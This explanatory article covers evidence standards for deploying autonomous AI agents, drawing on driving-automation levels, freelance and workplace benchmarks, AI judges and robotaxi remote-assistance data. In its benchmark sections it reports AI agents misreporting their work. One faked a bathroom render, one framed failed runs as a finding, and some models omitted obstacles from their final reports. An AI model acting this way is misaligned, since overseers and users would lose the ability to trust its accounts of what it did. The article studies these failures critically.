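# Standards of evidence for the successful deployment of autonomous AI agents

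## From prototype to independent use: the claims that need evidence

An AI agent is an artificial-intelligence system that pursues a goal by using tools over many steps. An ordinary chatbot answers a question and stops, but an agent given the same question may search a database, run a program or send an email, then use the result to choose its next action. Companies sell agents for programming, customer service, bookkeeping and other work, often on the basis of a demonstration or a high score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. Neither shows how well the agent will do real work week after week without people stepping in to fix its mistakes. Standards of evidence for deployment are the rules that buyers, regulators and researchers use to decide whether an agent is ready for such independent use.

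Take an online retailer that wants an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's message, finds the order, checks it against the shop's refund policy, pays the money back or declines, and writes a reply. (The retailer is imaginary, and so are all its figures.)

The retailer first has to specify which refunds its claim covers. A system's *operating domain* is the set of tasks, places and conditions that its makers intend it for and make a claim about. Here it might be refund requests written in English by US customers, for orders under $200, within 60 days of delivery. Car engineers have developed this idea in the most detail. SAE International's *J3016* (2018), a standard vocabulary for driving automation, uses the term "operational design domain" and gives the example of a vehicle that operates only inside one military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

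*Deployment* is the use of a system on real work, where its results affect people who rely on them. A *pilot* is a limited deployment that an organization runs to learn whether to expand it. Replaying last year's requests with the payment system disconnected would be neither for the retailer, because the results wouldn't affect any customers.

*Autonomy* is the degree to which an agent acts without user involvement, a definition that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) takes from earlier work. For the refund agent, the people involved are mostly the shop's clerks. Every definition of an AI agent includes autonomy, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), but the field has no standard way to measure it. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous", partly because it obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help for important functions. The US Department of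 Transportation also prefers "automated", according to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026).

### Five claims about one agent

Someone who announces that AI can now handle refunds could mean any of the following:

1. The task is technically feasible.
2. A prototype has done it.
3. The system does it in operation.
4. Many people use it.
5. It has a measurable economic effect.

People often confuse these claims. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Brooks (2026) attributes much of the confusion to people treating research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change as if they all moved at the same pace, when each moves at its own. The claims also need different evidence.

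A claim of feasibility needs the least evidence. The retailer's engineers can support it by showing that a language model can pick the order number out of an angry email, that the refund policy is clear enough to apply, and that the payment system accepts instructions from software. But parts that work separately may not work as a chain. If each of the agent's five steps succeeds 95% of the time and errors are independent, the whole chain succeeds 0.95⁵ of the time, or about 77%. To do better, the agent must catch some of its own errors, and testing the parts separately doesn't show whether it can.

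A single complete case is enough to show that a prototype has done the task, provided somebody kept a full record, including anything a person typed during the run. It shows very little else. In a test of a refund agent, for example, the team chooses the case, the database is a clean copy, and no money moves. Nobody in the test is trying to cheat, whereas a real refund desk also deals with people who falsely claim that a parcel never arrived and try a different story if the first one fails.

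Evidence for the claim about operation has to come from requests as they arrive, including the awkward ones. The retailer must fix the success criterion (the rule for deciding whether a case counts as a success) in advance and log every human intervention. It also has to wait for late disputes, because a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses may dispute the charge with the bank a month later. A customer whom it wrongly pays will probably never mention it, so someone has to check the payments. A pilot can supply all this evidence, but only for the conditions it covered. For example, three quiet weeks in February on orders under $50 are weak evidence of how the agent will perform in the week after Christmas.

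Measuring usage means counting how many retailers switched the agent on, how many still run it after six months, and what share of their refund requests pass through it. These numbers can be high even when the agent works badly, since a retailer may install it because a competitor did, and customers who want their money back have nowhere else to go. A dependable agent may also go unsold because it costs more than the clerks. An agent can have a million users and still leave half its cases for clerks to finish, so the five claims are not ordered in such a way that proving one proves those before it.

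Measuring an agent's economic effect requires a comparison with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same requests without the agent. Suppose the shop gets 10,000 requests a month, and clerks used to spend an average of six minutes on each, or 1,000 hours in total. The agent now settles 8,000 of them, and its vendor reports a saving of 800 hours. That figure assumes these requests would also have taken six minutes each, but the agent settled the easier ones. If the 2,000 it passed on had always needed fifteen minutes each, the other 8,000 had needed only 3.75 minutes each, or 500 hours in total. If a clerk then spends two minutes checking each of the agent's decisions, the checks take 267 hours and the real saving is 233. Those hours have economic value only if the clerks use them for other useful work or the retailer pays for fewer hours.

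### Technology readiness levels

Engineers have long had a scale for part of the progress from prototype to independent use. Technology readiness levels (TRLs), which NASA uses for its projects, run from 1, a basic principle, to 9, a system proven in operation. Other agencies use them too. The US Government Accountability Office's *Technology Readiness Levels* describes the practice as common, with some organizations tailoring the definitions to their own products.

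The NASA table in the National Research Council's *Definitions of Technology Readiness Levels* (2008) gives each level an exit criterion, the document a team must have to show that it has completed the level. For level 1, the document is a peer-reviewed publication. At level 3, software developers have a proof of concept whose components do not yet work together, which is roughly the feasibility claim. Level 6 covers prototypes on full-scale realistic problems, and level 7 covers prototypes in the operational environment with most of the bugs removed.

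At level 8, the system is finished and has been "flight qualified" through test and demonstration. For software, this means developers have debugged it thoroughly, integrated it with all the operational hardware and software, and demonstrated every function in simulated operational scenarios. The exit criterion is documented test performance. Level 9 is the same system after successful missions, and the exit criterion is documented mission results. The refund agent would reach level 8 once the final version, connected to the shop's real systems, had passed a large set of scripted requests. It would reach level 9 only with a record of successfully handling actual customers' requests, which can include cases the script writers didn't think of.

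It isn't always reasonable to insist on level 9. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) graded forecasts at level 8, since the chance to prove a weapon in operation depends on politics and war. Requiring level 9 is reasonable for a retailer's refund agent, because refund requests come in every day.

The scale has gaps when applied to agents. It includes no success rate, though one completed mission is meaningful evidence about a spacecraft and one correct refund is almost no evidence about a refund agent. It also leaves out the amount of human help, usage and economic effect. And a level applies only to a particular version of a system. In National Academies Press' *Grading NASA's Solar System Exploration Program*, which adapts a 1995 NASA white paper by John Mankins, a new engine for an existing reusable launch vehicle starts over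 at whatever lower level fits, not at level 9. Similarly, if the vendor of the refund agent replaces the underlying language model, months of good results from the old model are at best indirect evidence about the new one.

### Levels of driving automation

The best-known scale of automation is J3016, from the engineering standards body SAE International, which sorts driving systems into levels 0 to 5 by what the system does and what the human does. In the short descriptors of the current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), a system at level 1 or 2 supports steering, speed or both while a driver supervises continually. At level 3, the system drives under defined conditions, but a person must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. At level 4, it drives under defined conditions and does not need a human to take over to reduce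 risk. At level 5, it can do so in all conditions in which humans can drive.

Levels 3 and 4 differ in what happens when something goes wrong. SAE International's *J3016* (2021) defines a level 4 system as one that performs both the whole driving task within its operating domain and the fallback. If a component fails, or the car is about to leave its domain, the system brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", for instance by parking on the shoulder with the hazard lights on. Because the system does this itself, the person inside is a passenger and may be asleep.

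A maker who calls a refund agent "level 4" would be promising something similar. The agent handles requests inside its domain without a clerk standing by. When the order database goes down, or the request turns out to concern a $900 television, the agent freezes the case, moves no money and tells the customer that a person will reply. This promise is valuable but limited, because the agent can keep it without resolving the request, just as a car can keep it by stopping safely on the shoulder without getting the passenger to the airport.

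The operating domain can also be very small. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at level 4 for decades, and that a level 3 system for open roads in bad weather may be much harder to build. It therefore says that an accurate description of a feature at levels 1 to 4 must give both the level and the operating domain. Level 4 vehicles may still have people supporting them remotely. AVSC (2026), an industry consortium for automated-vehicle safety, calls remote assistance an important function for supporting level 4 and 5 vehicles.

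Manufacturers assign SAE levels according to design intent, and nobody measures them, which is what matters most for a standard of evidence. Under the 2018 edition from SAE International, a test car whose safety driver has to intervene is still level 4 if the manufacturer designed the feature for level 4. Similarly, a level 5 feature does not drop to level 4 because it meets one road it cannot manage. That edition also states that no practical set of tests could conclusively verify a level, and that a level implies no judgment about performance. The current edition repeats that the document is not a safety standard. These rules are sensible for a vocabulary, but they mean that "level 4" in a company's brochure describes what the company set out to build.

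### Working alone and working well

A claim that an agent works autonomously needs both its success rate and the amount of human involvement, measured on the same cases and reported together. Suppose two shops use the same refund agent. In the first, every decision goes straight to payment, and 88 in 100 are correct. In the second, a clerk reviews each decision before any money moves and catches 11 of the 12 errors, so 99 in 100 are correct. The second shop gets better results, but its agent has hardly any autonomy. Reporting only the 99 percent would credit the agent with the clerk's work, and reporting only that the first shop has no human involvement would leave out its 12 errors.

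*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) illustrates the general point with an example agent. Its developers can place it at any of five levels of autonomy by changing how much they involve the user, while keeping the model, tools, environment and user's request the same. Autonomy in this sense is a design decision and need not follow capability closely. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies this distinction to organizations, using one scale for what an agent can do and another for how much autonomy it may have. An agent's capability informs the decision about how much autonomy to grant, but doesn't settle it. The retailer might have an agent that could safely pay out $5,000 and still cap it at $200.

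Measurement has lagged behind this distinction. *Defining AI Agents* finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, and endorses measuring how much user involvement an agent requests. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) reviews approaches that measure different things. Some researchers rank tasks by how long they take a person, from minutes to months. Others sort systems by whether a human is in the loop (approving actions), on the loop (watching, able to step in) or off it. The first approach doesn't account for human oversight, so a six-minute refund counts as a short task whether or not a clerk approves it.

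Counting an agent's requests for help is a better measure of autonomy, but a developer can improve the count without improving the agent by removing its means of asking. An agent that approved every refund would never need a clerk. It would be fast, please customers and get a perfect score for autonomy, even though it would approve refunds that should be refused.

Nobody can judge whether that agent has failed until someone has defined its purpose, so a standard has to begin there. Any standard must answer four questions: success at what, judged by whom, with how much help, and compared with what. For the retailer, success might mean making the decision that the written policy requires on any request within the operating domain, and putting the right sum in the right account. The choice of judge can change the score on the same cases. For example, a vendor may count a request as resolved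 when the customer stops writing, even though some of those customers have given up. Help includes clerks approving payments or rewording confusing messages before the agent sees them, as well as work by any staff the vendor employs out of sight. The comparison matters because clerks make mistakes too. An agent that gets 95 refunds in 100 right is a poor replacement for clerks who get 98 right, but a large improvement on a backlog in which customers wait three weeks for any answer.

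## Judging whether a piece of work succeeded

There are four common ways to judge a finished piece of work. A program can test it, a grader can score it against a rubric (a list of separate requirements), an expert can compare it with a professional's version, or the person who needs the work can decide whether to accept it. These methods often give different results for the same work, and sometimes an agent that fails by one method does fairly well by another.

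Automatic tests are the cheapest method. The retailer could use a program to compare every refund the agent pays with the amount the policy requires. But a program misses errors nobody wrote a check for, such as a message promising the customer $40 when the agent has paid $14. The tests can also be faulty. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis screened a popular coding benchmark and flagged nearly half of its tasks as broken.

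A rubric can cover tone, completeness and other things that are hard to check with code, but adding up the points can hide a serious failure. An agent that finds the right order, applies the right rule and writes a kind reply but sends the money to the wrong account might score nine out of ten. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office projects, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed the largest share of rubric items of any model but met every item on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Some requirements are also hard to write down. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried rubrics in *Remote Labor Index* but dropped them because a design could satisfy every listed item and still look unprofessional.

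Comparing the agent's work with a professional's version avoids that problem, since the grader can see what good work looks like. But the result then depends on how good that professional was, and an agent compared with a careless clerk only has to meet a low standard.

User acceptance is the measure closest to the work's purpose. But users don't notice every error, and some, such as a customer the agent wrongly paid, have reasons not to complain.

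### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index (RLI) in October 2025. The index combines the last two methods. Its human judges compare an agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Its main measure is the automation rate, the share of whole projects on which the judges find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

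The benchmark has 240 projects, most of them real freelance jobs. Mazeika and colleagues started with the 64 categories of work on the freelance marketplace Upwork and kept the 43 that suited a standardized test. They hired 358 experienced freelancers, who supplied 550 past projects for an average of $41 each. After several rounds of checking and some additions from outside Upwork, the final set covers 23 of the Upwork categories. Each project has the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. One client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and another, a tree-care company, wants a one-minute animated advertisement. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

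Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* excludes physical work, teamwork, and work whose results take months to appear, such as improving a site's search ranking. It also excludes anything that requires talking to the client, such as customer service, so the retailer could learn very little from a high score about how an agent would handle refunds. Back-end programming was left out because judges couldn't easily inspect it on a web page. That exclusion doesn't make the test easier, since programming is one of the things agents do best.

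Three judges assess each deliverable, and the majority decides. They know which version is the professional's. They have up to 20 minutes per project and use 11.4 on average. That is little time to find the flaws in a large 3D model, so some bad work may get through, although the team also audits every deliverable the judges pass.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost every project failed, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The figure therefore can't show whether judges agree about which few projects succeeded. A second measurement is more informative. When judges had to say which of two agents' deliverables was better, or call a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance. Mazeika and colleagues predict that agreement on the automation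 rate will fall as agents' work becomes more complex.

A score of 100% on the RLI is also higher than the average freelancer would get. The freelancers chose which past work to sell, and presumably few chose their worst. A second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes fall short of the first, but the RLI has no human score to show how often.

At launch the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, reached an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Their combined price was $1,720 of the whole set's $143,991, so they were cheaper than average. Across all the agents, the successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts. The failures were often crude. In about 400 evaluations, the judges found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%, and some deliverables had more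 than one of these problems. Some videos ran for eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes. An automatic test would catch a file that doesn't open or a video that is too short, but a person would have to check whether a drawing looks like a child's.

By mid-2026 the best score was about six times as high. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. That figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the judges could evaluate the other 22. If Fable 5 had failed all 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Scale Labs now both give 15.8%. This matches 38 successes in 240 projects, which would mean that Fable 5 passed three of the missing 22. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's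 GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

Part of the rise may come from a better setup for the agents. In 2025 the agents ran in fairly general software with a budget of up to $30 per project. In 2026 the team used the companies' own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and let them operate graphical programs. Each agent got a virtual desktop with over 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second AI agent criticized the work, and the first revised it until the second approved it or the money ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, because of the model's higher prices, according to the Center for AI Safety.

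Someone deciding whether to use an agent can reasonably ignore these changes, because the agent will come with its software anyway. They matter more to anyone measuring how fast the models are improving, since the published scores don't separate improvements in the models from changes in the software. The unequal budgets are probably a smaller problem, because the team chose limits that most projects wouldn't reach.

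The budgets show that an automation rate is a poor guide to cost. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each of its 38 successes would have cost about $950, while the median professional charged $200. The real figure is lower by an unknown amount, but neither figure for Fable 5 includes the cost of having people review 240 deliverables to find the 38 good ones. A client using an agent would also have to review its work, without a professional's version for comparison.

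Yanakiev (2026), in *Can AI agents replace freelancers?*, found that the top score on the Remote Labor Index (RLI) leaderboard was still 15.8% on September 7, 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then, so the figure probably understates what the best agents can do now. Outsiders also have a limited ability to check the scores, because the team sensibly keeps 230 of the projects out of training data by making only ten public. Epoch AI, a research organization, labels the RLI "Not enough info" on the *Remote Labor Index* page of its benchmark collection.

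### When an AI does the judging

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to see whether it could replace human judges. This AI judge opened the professional's files and the AI's files in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The team adjusted one threshold until the AI judge passed about 3% of the work of four earlier agents, close to the human judges' 3.3%.

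The team then gave the AI judge work from two newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% passed by people, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. Its pass rates were therefore about 2.9 and 2.3 times too high. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may be useful for telling which of two agents is better, but it was no use for deciding whether either was good enough.

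An AI judge tends to miss faults for the same reasons that an AI worker makes them. In one of GPT-5.5's projects, the client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean plan, furniture layouts and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. An architect would build a 3D model of the room and render the pictures from it. GPT-5.5 built a malformed model without textures, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom. The picture looks fine on its own, so a judge has to open the 3D project and look at the geometry to catch the fake. Current agents are bad at operating that kind of software, whether they are doing the work or judging it.

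There are probably two further causes. First, the team set the threshold on work from older models, whose failures were often obvious. Stronger models' failures are harder to spot. The Decoder reports that on AA-Briefcase they meet the obvious requirements but miss details that appear only when someone pieces several documents together. A threshold that works for truncated videos may not work for faked renders. Second, in the 2026 set-up, an AI critic reviewed the deliverables before submission. The remaining faults were disproportionately ones that AI reviewers miss, so a second AI reviewer's approval was weaker evidence of success than it would otherwise have been.

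High agreement with people doesn't rule out this kind of error. On GPT-5.5's projects, the AI judge could have agreed with the human verdict up to 88 times in 100 and still produced a score nearly three times too high, because real successes were so rare that a dozen mistaken passes outnumbered them. Anyone who uses an AI judge should therefore examine its mistaken passes separately and have people check a fresh sample whenever the underlying model changes. The retailer, for instance, could have an AI judge read all 8,000 of the month's settled cases, but it would need a clerk to check some of the cases the judge passed.

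### Tasks with the context left in

Even a perfect judge can produce a misleading result if the tasks are unlike the job. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, released in September 2025, showed AI models near human parity on tasks such as writing, web search and administration, according to Mazeika and colleagues. A month later, the best agent on the RLI scored 2.5%. Both results can be right, because GDPval covers particular tasks that many professions share, while the RLI covers whole projects, many of them in design, video and architecture.

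According to Under30CEO, SemiAnalysis argues that every GDPval task puts all the necessary details in the prompt, whereas gathering those details is a large part of most jobs. SemiAnalysis also points out that GDPval's human experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time on a subset of the tasks. OpenAI found that its automated grader agreed with the experts about five points less often than that, and doesn't regard the grader as a full substitute for them. In November 2026 SemiAnalysis released its own test, GDPx, in which an agent has to find the information it needs. One task requires searching about 2,000 files on a mock private equity deal. The best model scored 12% overall, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

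Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work. In the first test, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher picked three tasks that people at Epoch had done and judged the agents' results personally. The agents failed all three. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger test from October 2026, in which six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model got roughly what a new employee would get, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task, without human help.

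*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on a rubric based on what Epoch's graders expect of employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task.

Hong and colleagues argue that the 65% score does not show the models were two-thirds of the way to doing the job, because the models may have earned their points on the easier items. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. Fable 5.1 produced an overcrowded chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style. By the standard Epoch applies to people, all of the deliverables that earned the 65% score would have been rejected or revised.

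Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026; dated November 17, 2026 in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*). Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. None met Epoch's "employee standard", so leading a capability index was evidently not enough to do this work acceptably.

These tests cover only eleven tasks at one small research organization, and a law firm or a warehouse might get quite different results. The way tasks are selected also makes the agents look worse. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that agents master, the remaining ones will make agents look unready no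 matter how much work they have taken over. A fair report would list the removed tasks beside the scores.

The retailer should still copy this design. It could give the agent last month's messy requests and the same access to orders and policies that a new clerk gets, then ask the person who runs the refund desk which of the agent's decisions could go out unchanged.

### Code that passes its tests

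Software is a good place to compare automatic tests with acceptance, because programmers use both every day. After an agent changes a program, tests check whether the program behaves as it should. Then a maintainer, someone responsible for the project's code, decides whether to merge the change into the official version. The maintainer also cares whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves the rest of the program in good order, since other people will work with it for years.

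METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had maintainers of open-source projects review AI-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of these changes, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. Human contributors normally revise their work after criticism, but the agents, which dated from 2024 and 2025, had no chance to do so. The rejection rate for current agents may well be lower, but the study shows that a test score can overstate the amount of usable work by a factor of about two.

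Newer benchmarks try to measure acceptance directly. In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched *FrontierCode 2.0*, which grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. On this stricter test, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. These grades are still predictions of what a maintainer would do, but a team that already uses an agent can count the changes its own maintainers merge and how many they later have to undo.

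### The agent's own report

Agents usually finish with a message about what they have done, but a message reporting success is weak evidence that the work succeeded. The same system produces both the work and the message, so a misunderstanding that spoils the work will usually make the message wrong too.

In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models, and it set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Its report was fluent and consistent with its data, but a reader who didn't check the settings would have learned something false. The Center for AI Safety saw that agents working on RLI projects tended to be too optimistic about their own output and seldom examined it critically, so the team added a separate critic.

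An agent's report can also mislead by omission. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI disclosed that in two of its tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The same models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, so a model can behave better while reporting less fully. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the omissions, but someone who runs the models in other software can't assume the same improvement.

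An omission is particularly hard to catch because the message looks just like one about a job that went well. Suppose the refund agent can't open the file with the December holiday rules. It applies the ordinary 60-day limit, refuses a customer who qualified for a refund, and writes "Request reviewed under current policy." The log of the agent's actions would show the failed attempt to open the file, and the holiday rules would show that the decision was wrong. The retailer should count successes from records like these and use the agent's messages mainly to find cases where it reports trouble.

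## Counting the human help behind autonomous operation

The records that show whether the refund agent succeeded can also show how much of the work people did. A *human intervention* is any act by a person during operation that corrects, approves, redirects or takes over the system's work. Before the retailer calls its agent independent, it has to count these acts, along with the work people do after the agent has finished:

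- approvals, such as a clerk clicking "yes" before a payment goes out
- corrections, such as changing a refund from $40 to $14
- takeovers, in which a clerk finishes the case
- remote assistance, meaning help given from a distance by staff whom the user doesn't see, such as a vendor's employees interpreting difficult messages for the agent
- physical rescue, which a refund agent won't need but a stalled car may
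- checking and repair afterwards, such as auditing payments or apologizing to a customer whom the agent wrongly refused

Some acts fit two of these descriptions. When a vendor's employee in another city approves a payment, that is both an approval and remote assistance, and the retailer should count it once. Checking and repair are the easiest to leave out of the count, because they happen after the agent's log of the case ends, often in another department.

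*Interventions per case* is the number of interventions divided by the number of cases, including the cases that needed none. *Human minutes per case* is the total time people spend on the cases, including checking and repair, divided by the same number of cases.

The two measures can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose the retailer tries two agents on 100 requests each. Agent A needs help 5 times, and each time a clerk spends 40 minutes untangling a dispute. Agent B asks 60 questions, and a clerk answers each in a minute. A has 0.05 interventions per case and B has 0.6, so A looks twelve times as independent. But A takes 200 minutes of the clerks' time, or 2 minutes per case, while B takes 60, or 0.6 minutes per case.

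The order can flip again if the clerks have other work, because they also need time after each interruption to get back to what they were doing. If that takes *s* minutes, A uses 200 + 5*s* minutes of the clerks' time and B uses 60 + 60*s*, so B uses more once *s* exceeds about two and a half minutes. The retailer could give all the questions to one clerk who does nothing else, but then it pays that clerk to wait. It should therefore record both the minutes people spend helping and the minutes it pays them to be available.

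### Remote staff behind robotaxis

Remote assistance is well documented for robotaxis, although companies released much of the information under pressure. In 2023, the New York Times reported that Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle and that workers intervened every 2.5 to five miles, according to passages quoted on DSHR's Blog (2023). Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied on an internet forum that the cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time on average. Gizmodo reported that the company later added that a session typically occurred every four to five miles.

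Saying that Cruise's cars got help "every four to five miles" makes the help sound far more frequent than saying they got it "2–4% of the time", though both figures describe the same cars. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* quotes Vogt's explanation that the cars often opened a session before they were certain to need help, and resolved many of the sessions before a person looked. Many others were requests for confirmation that took seconds, while some took longer because staff had to guide the car through a tricky situation.

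Cruise employed one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. If each car needed help 2–4% of the time, an assistant working continuously could serve 25 to 50 cars, so Cruise had some spare capacity. Since so few of the 1.5 workers per vehicle were remote assistants, most probably did other work.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since disclosed more about its remote staff. *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 vehicles giving over 400,000 rides a week. That is about one agent for every 43 vehicles. Seventy agents on duty around the clock supply 705,600 minutes a week, or at most about 1.8 minutes per ride. They must spend less time than that helping, since they also wait for requests. But the calculation leaves out rider support, mechanics and the people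 who fetch stranded cars.

Waymo's remote agents advise the car's software, which can reject the advice, but they do not drive the cars. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. A single figure for "remote assistance" would count these takeovers together with answers to yes-or-no questions.

No company has published how often its remote staff intervene, which is the number that would matter most. Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies the senator questioned in February 2026 refused to disclose it. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied only that the frequency varies. Waymo's reply, published with Aurora's, called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests is not material to understanding the system's performance, because the software resolves the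 vast majority of requests before an agent answers. That objection is a good reason to publish the number of requests alongside the number that agents answer, rather than withhold both.

Short interventions can also have serious consequences. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, federal investigators found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The companies had all assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice. A log of human help should therefore record both how long the help took and whether it was correct.

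### When many cars need help at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

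This worked for the first few hours. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to its state regulator that signals had been out since about noon without notable trouble, but that requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume at about 5 p.m. Remote agents fell behind, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

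Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside assistance. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo cautions that not all the stops were at dark signals and that some were caused by ordinary traffic. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it appears to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars.

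The 96% figure should be read alongside the remaining stops. SFCTA counted at least 63 manual retrievals, at least two of them by first responders. Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters responding to two fires, one of them the substation fire itself. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency personnel once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A count of Waymo's own staff hours would miss the work of these dispatchers and first responders, so a proper count has to include help from people the company doesn't employ.

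Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That is mostly right, although the software's rules for when to request human confirmation were part of the problem. Waymo had set those rules during its early deployment. A cautious request does little harm at one broken signal, but it can be harmful when hundreds of cars send one at the same time.

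A sudden rise in requests can quickly overwhelm remote agents. Suppose 70 agents support 3,000 cars, and each car needs two answers an hour that take 20 seconds each (these rates are invented). That is about 33 agents' worth of work, which 70 can easily supply. If 800 of the cars enter a blackout and each needs 20 answers an hour, the total rises to about 113 agents' worth, even though the other 2,200 cars are driving as usual. A few such hours would hardly change the yearly average demand for help, but cars would be stuck waiting for answers during them.

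Each problem may also take longer to solve in a crisis. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out in a comment that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. A remote agent who treats each car separately may give otherwise good advice that a car can't follow because another car is in its way.

Waymo has made the same surge less likely. It can now notify cars of a regional outage so that they don't need to request help at dark traffic signals, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. It also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests. But a different emergency could make every car request help at once for another reason. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to vehicles or when it would increase capacity.

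The California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo in May for its procedures during operational disruptions and approved an expansion of its service in August. The approval letter, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), shows that staff reviewed whether a written safety plan met the commission's requirements. Such a review is weaker evidence than a measured response time under heavy load. By August, Waymo was operating in 15 US cities, where its cars kept encountering situations they were not prepared to handle, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

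The retailer faces the same risk. If its agent passes 2,000 requests a month to clerks, they average about 67 a day, but a courier strike in December could produce a thousand unusual cases in one morning. The retailer should report the longest wait for a clerk on its worst day alongside the monthly average, and should test what the agent does when no clerk answers.

### Why disengagement counts mislead

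Long before these disclosures, people compared self-driving companies by miles driven per "disengagement", an occasion when the automated mode switches off because of a failure or because the test driver has to take over for safety. California has required companies to report their miles, vehicles and disengagements, so journalists and investors could calculate this figure and rank the companies.

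The ranking depended heavily on where the cars drove. A company that moved half its testing from downtown streets to empty suburban roads would improve its score without changing its software. The ranking also depended on the drivers, since nervous drivers take over more often than relaxed ones, and on someone's judgment of whether safety required each takeover. A company that told its drivers to wait a little longer before taking over would improve its score while taking more risk.

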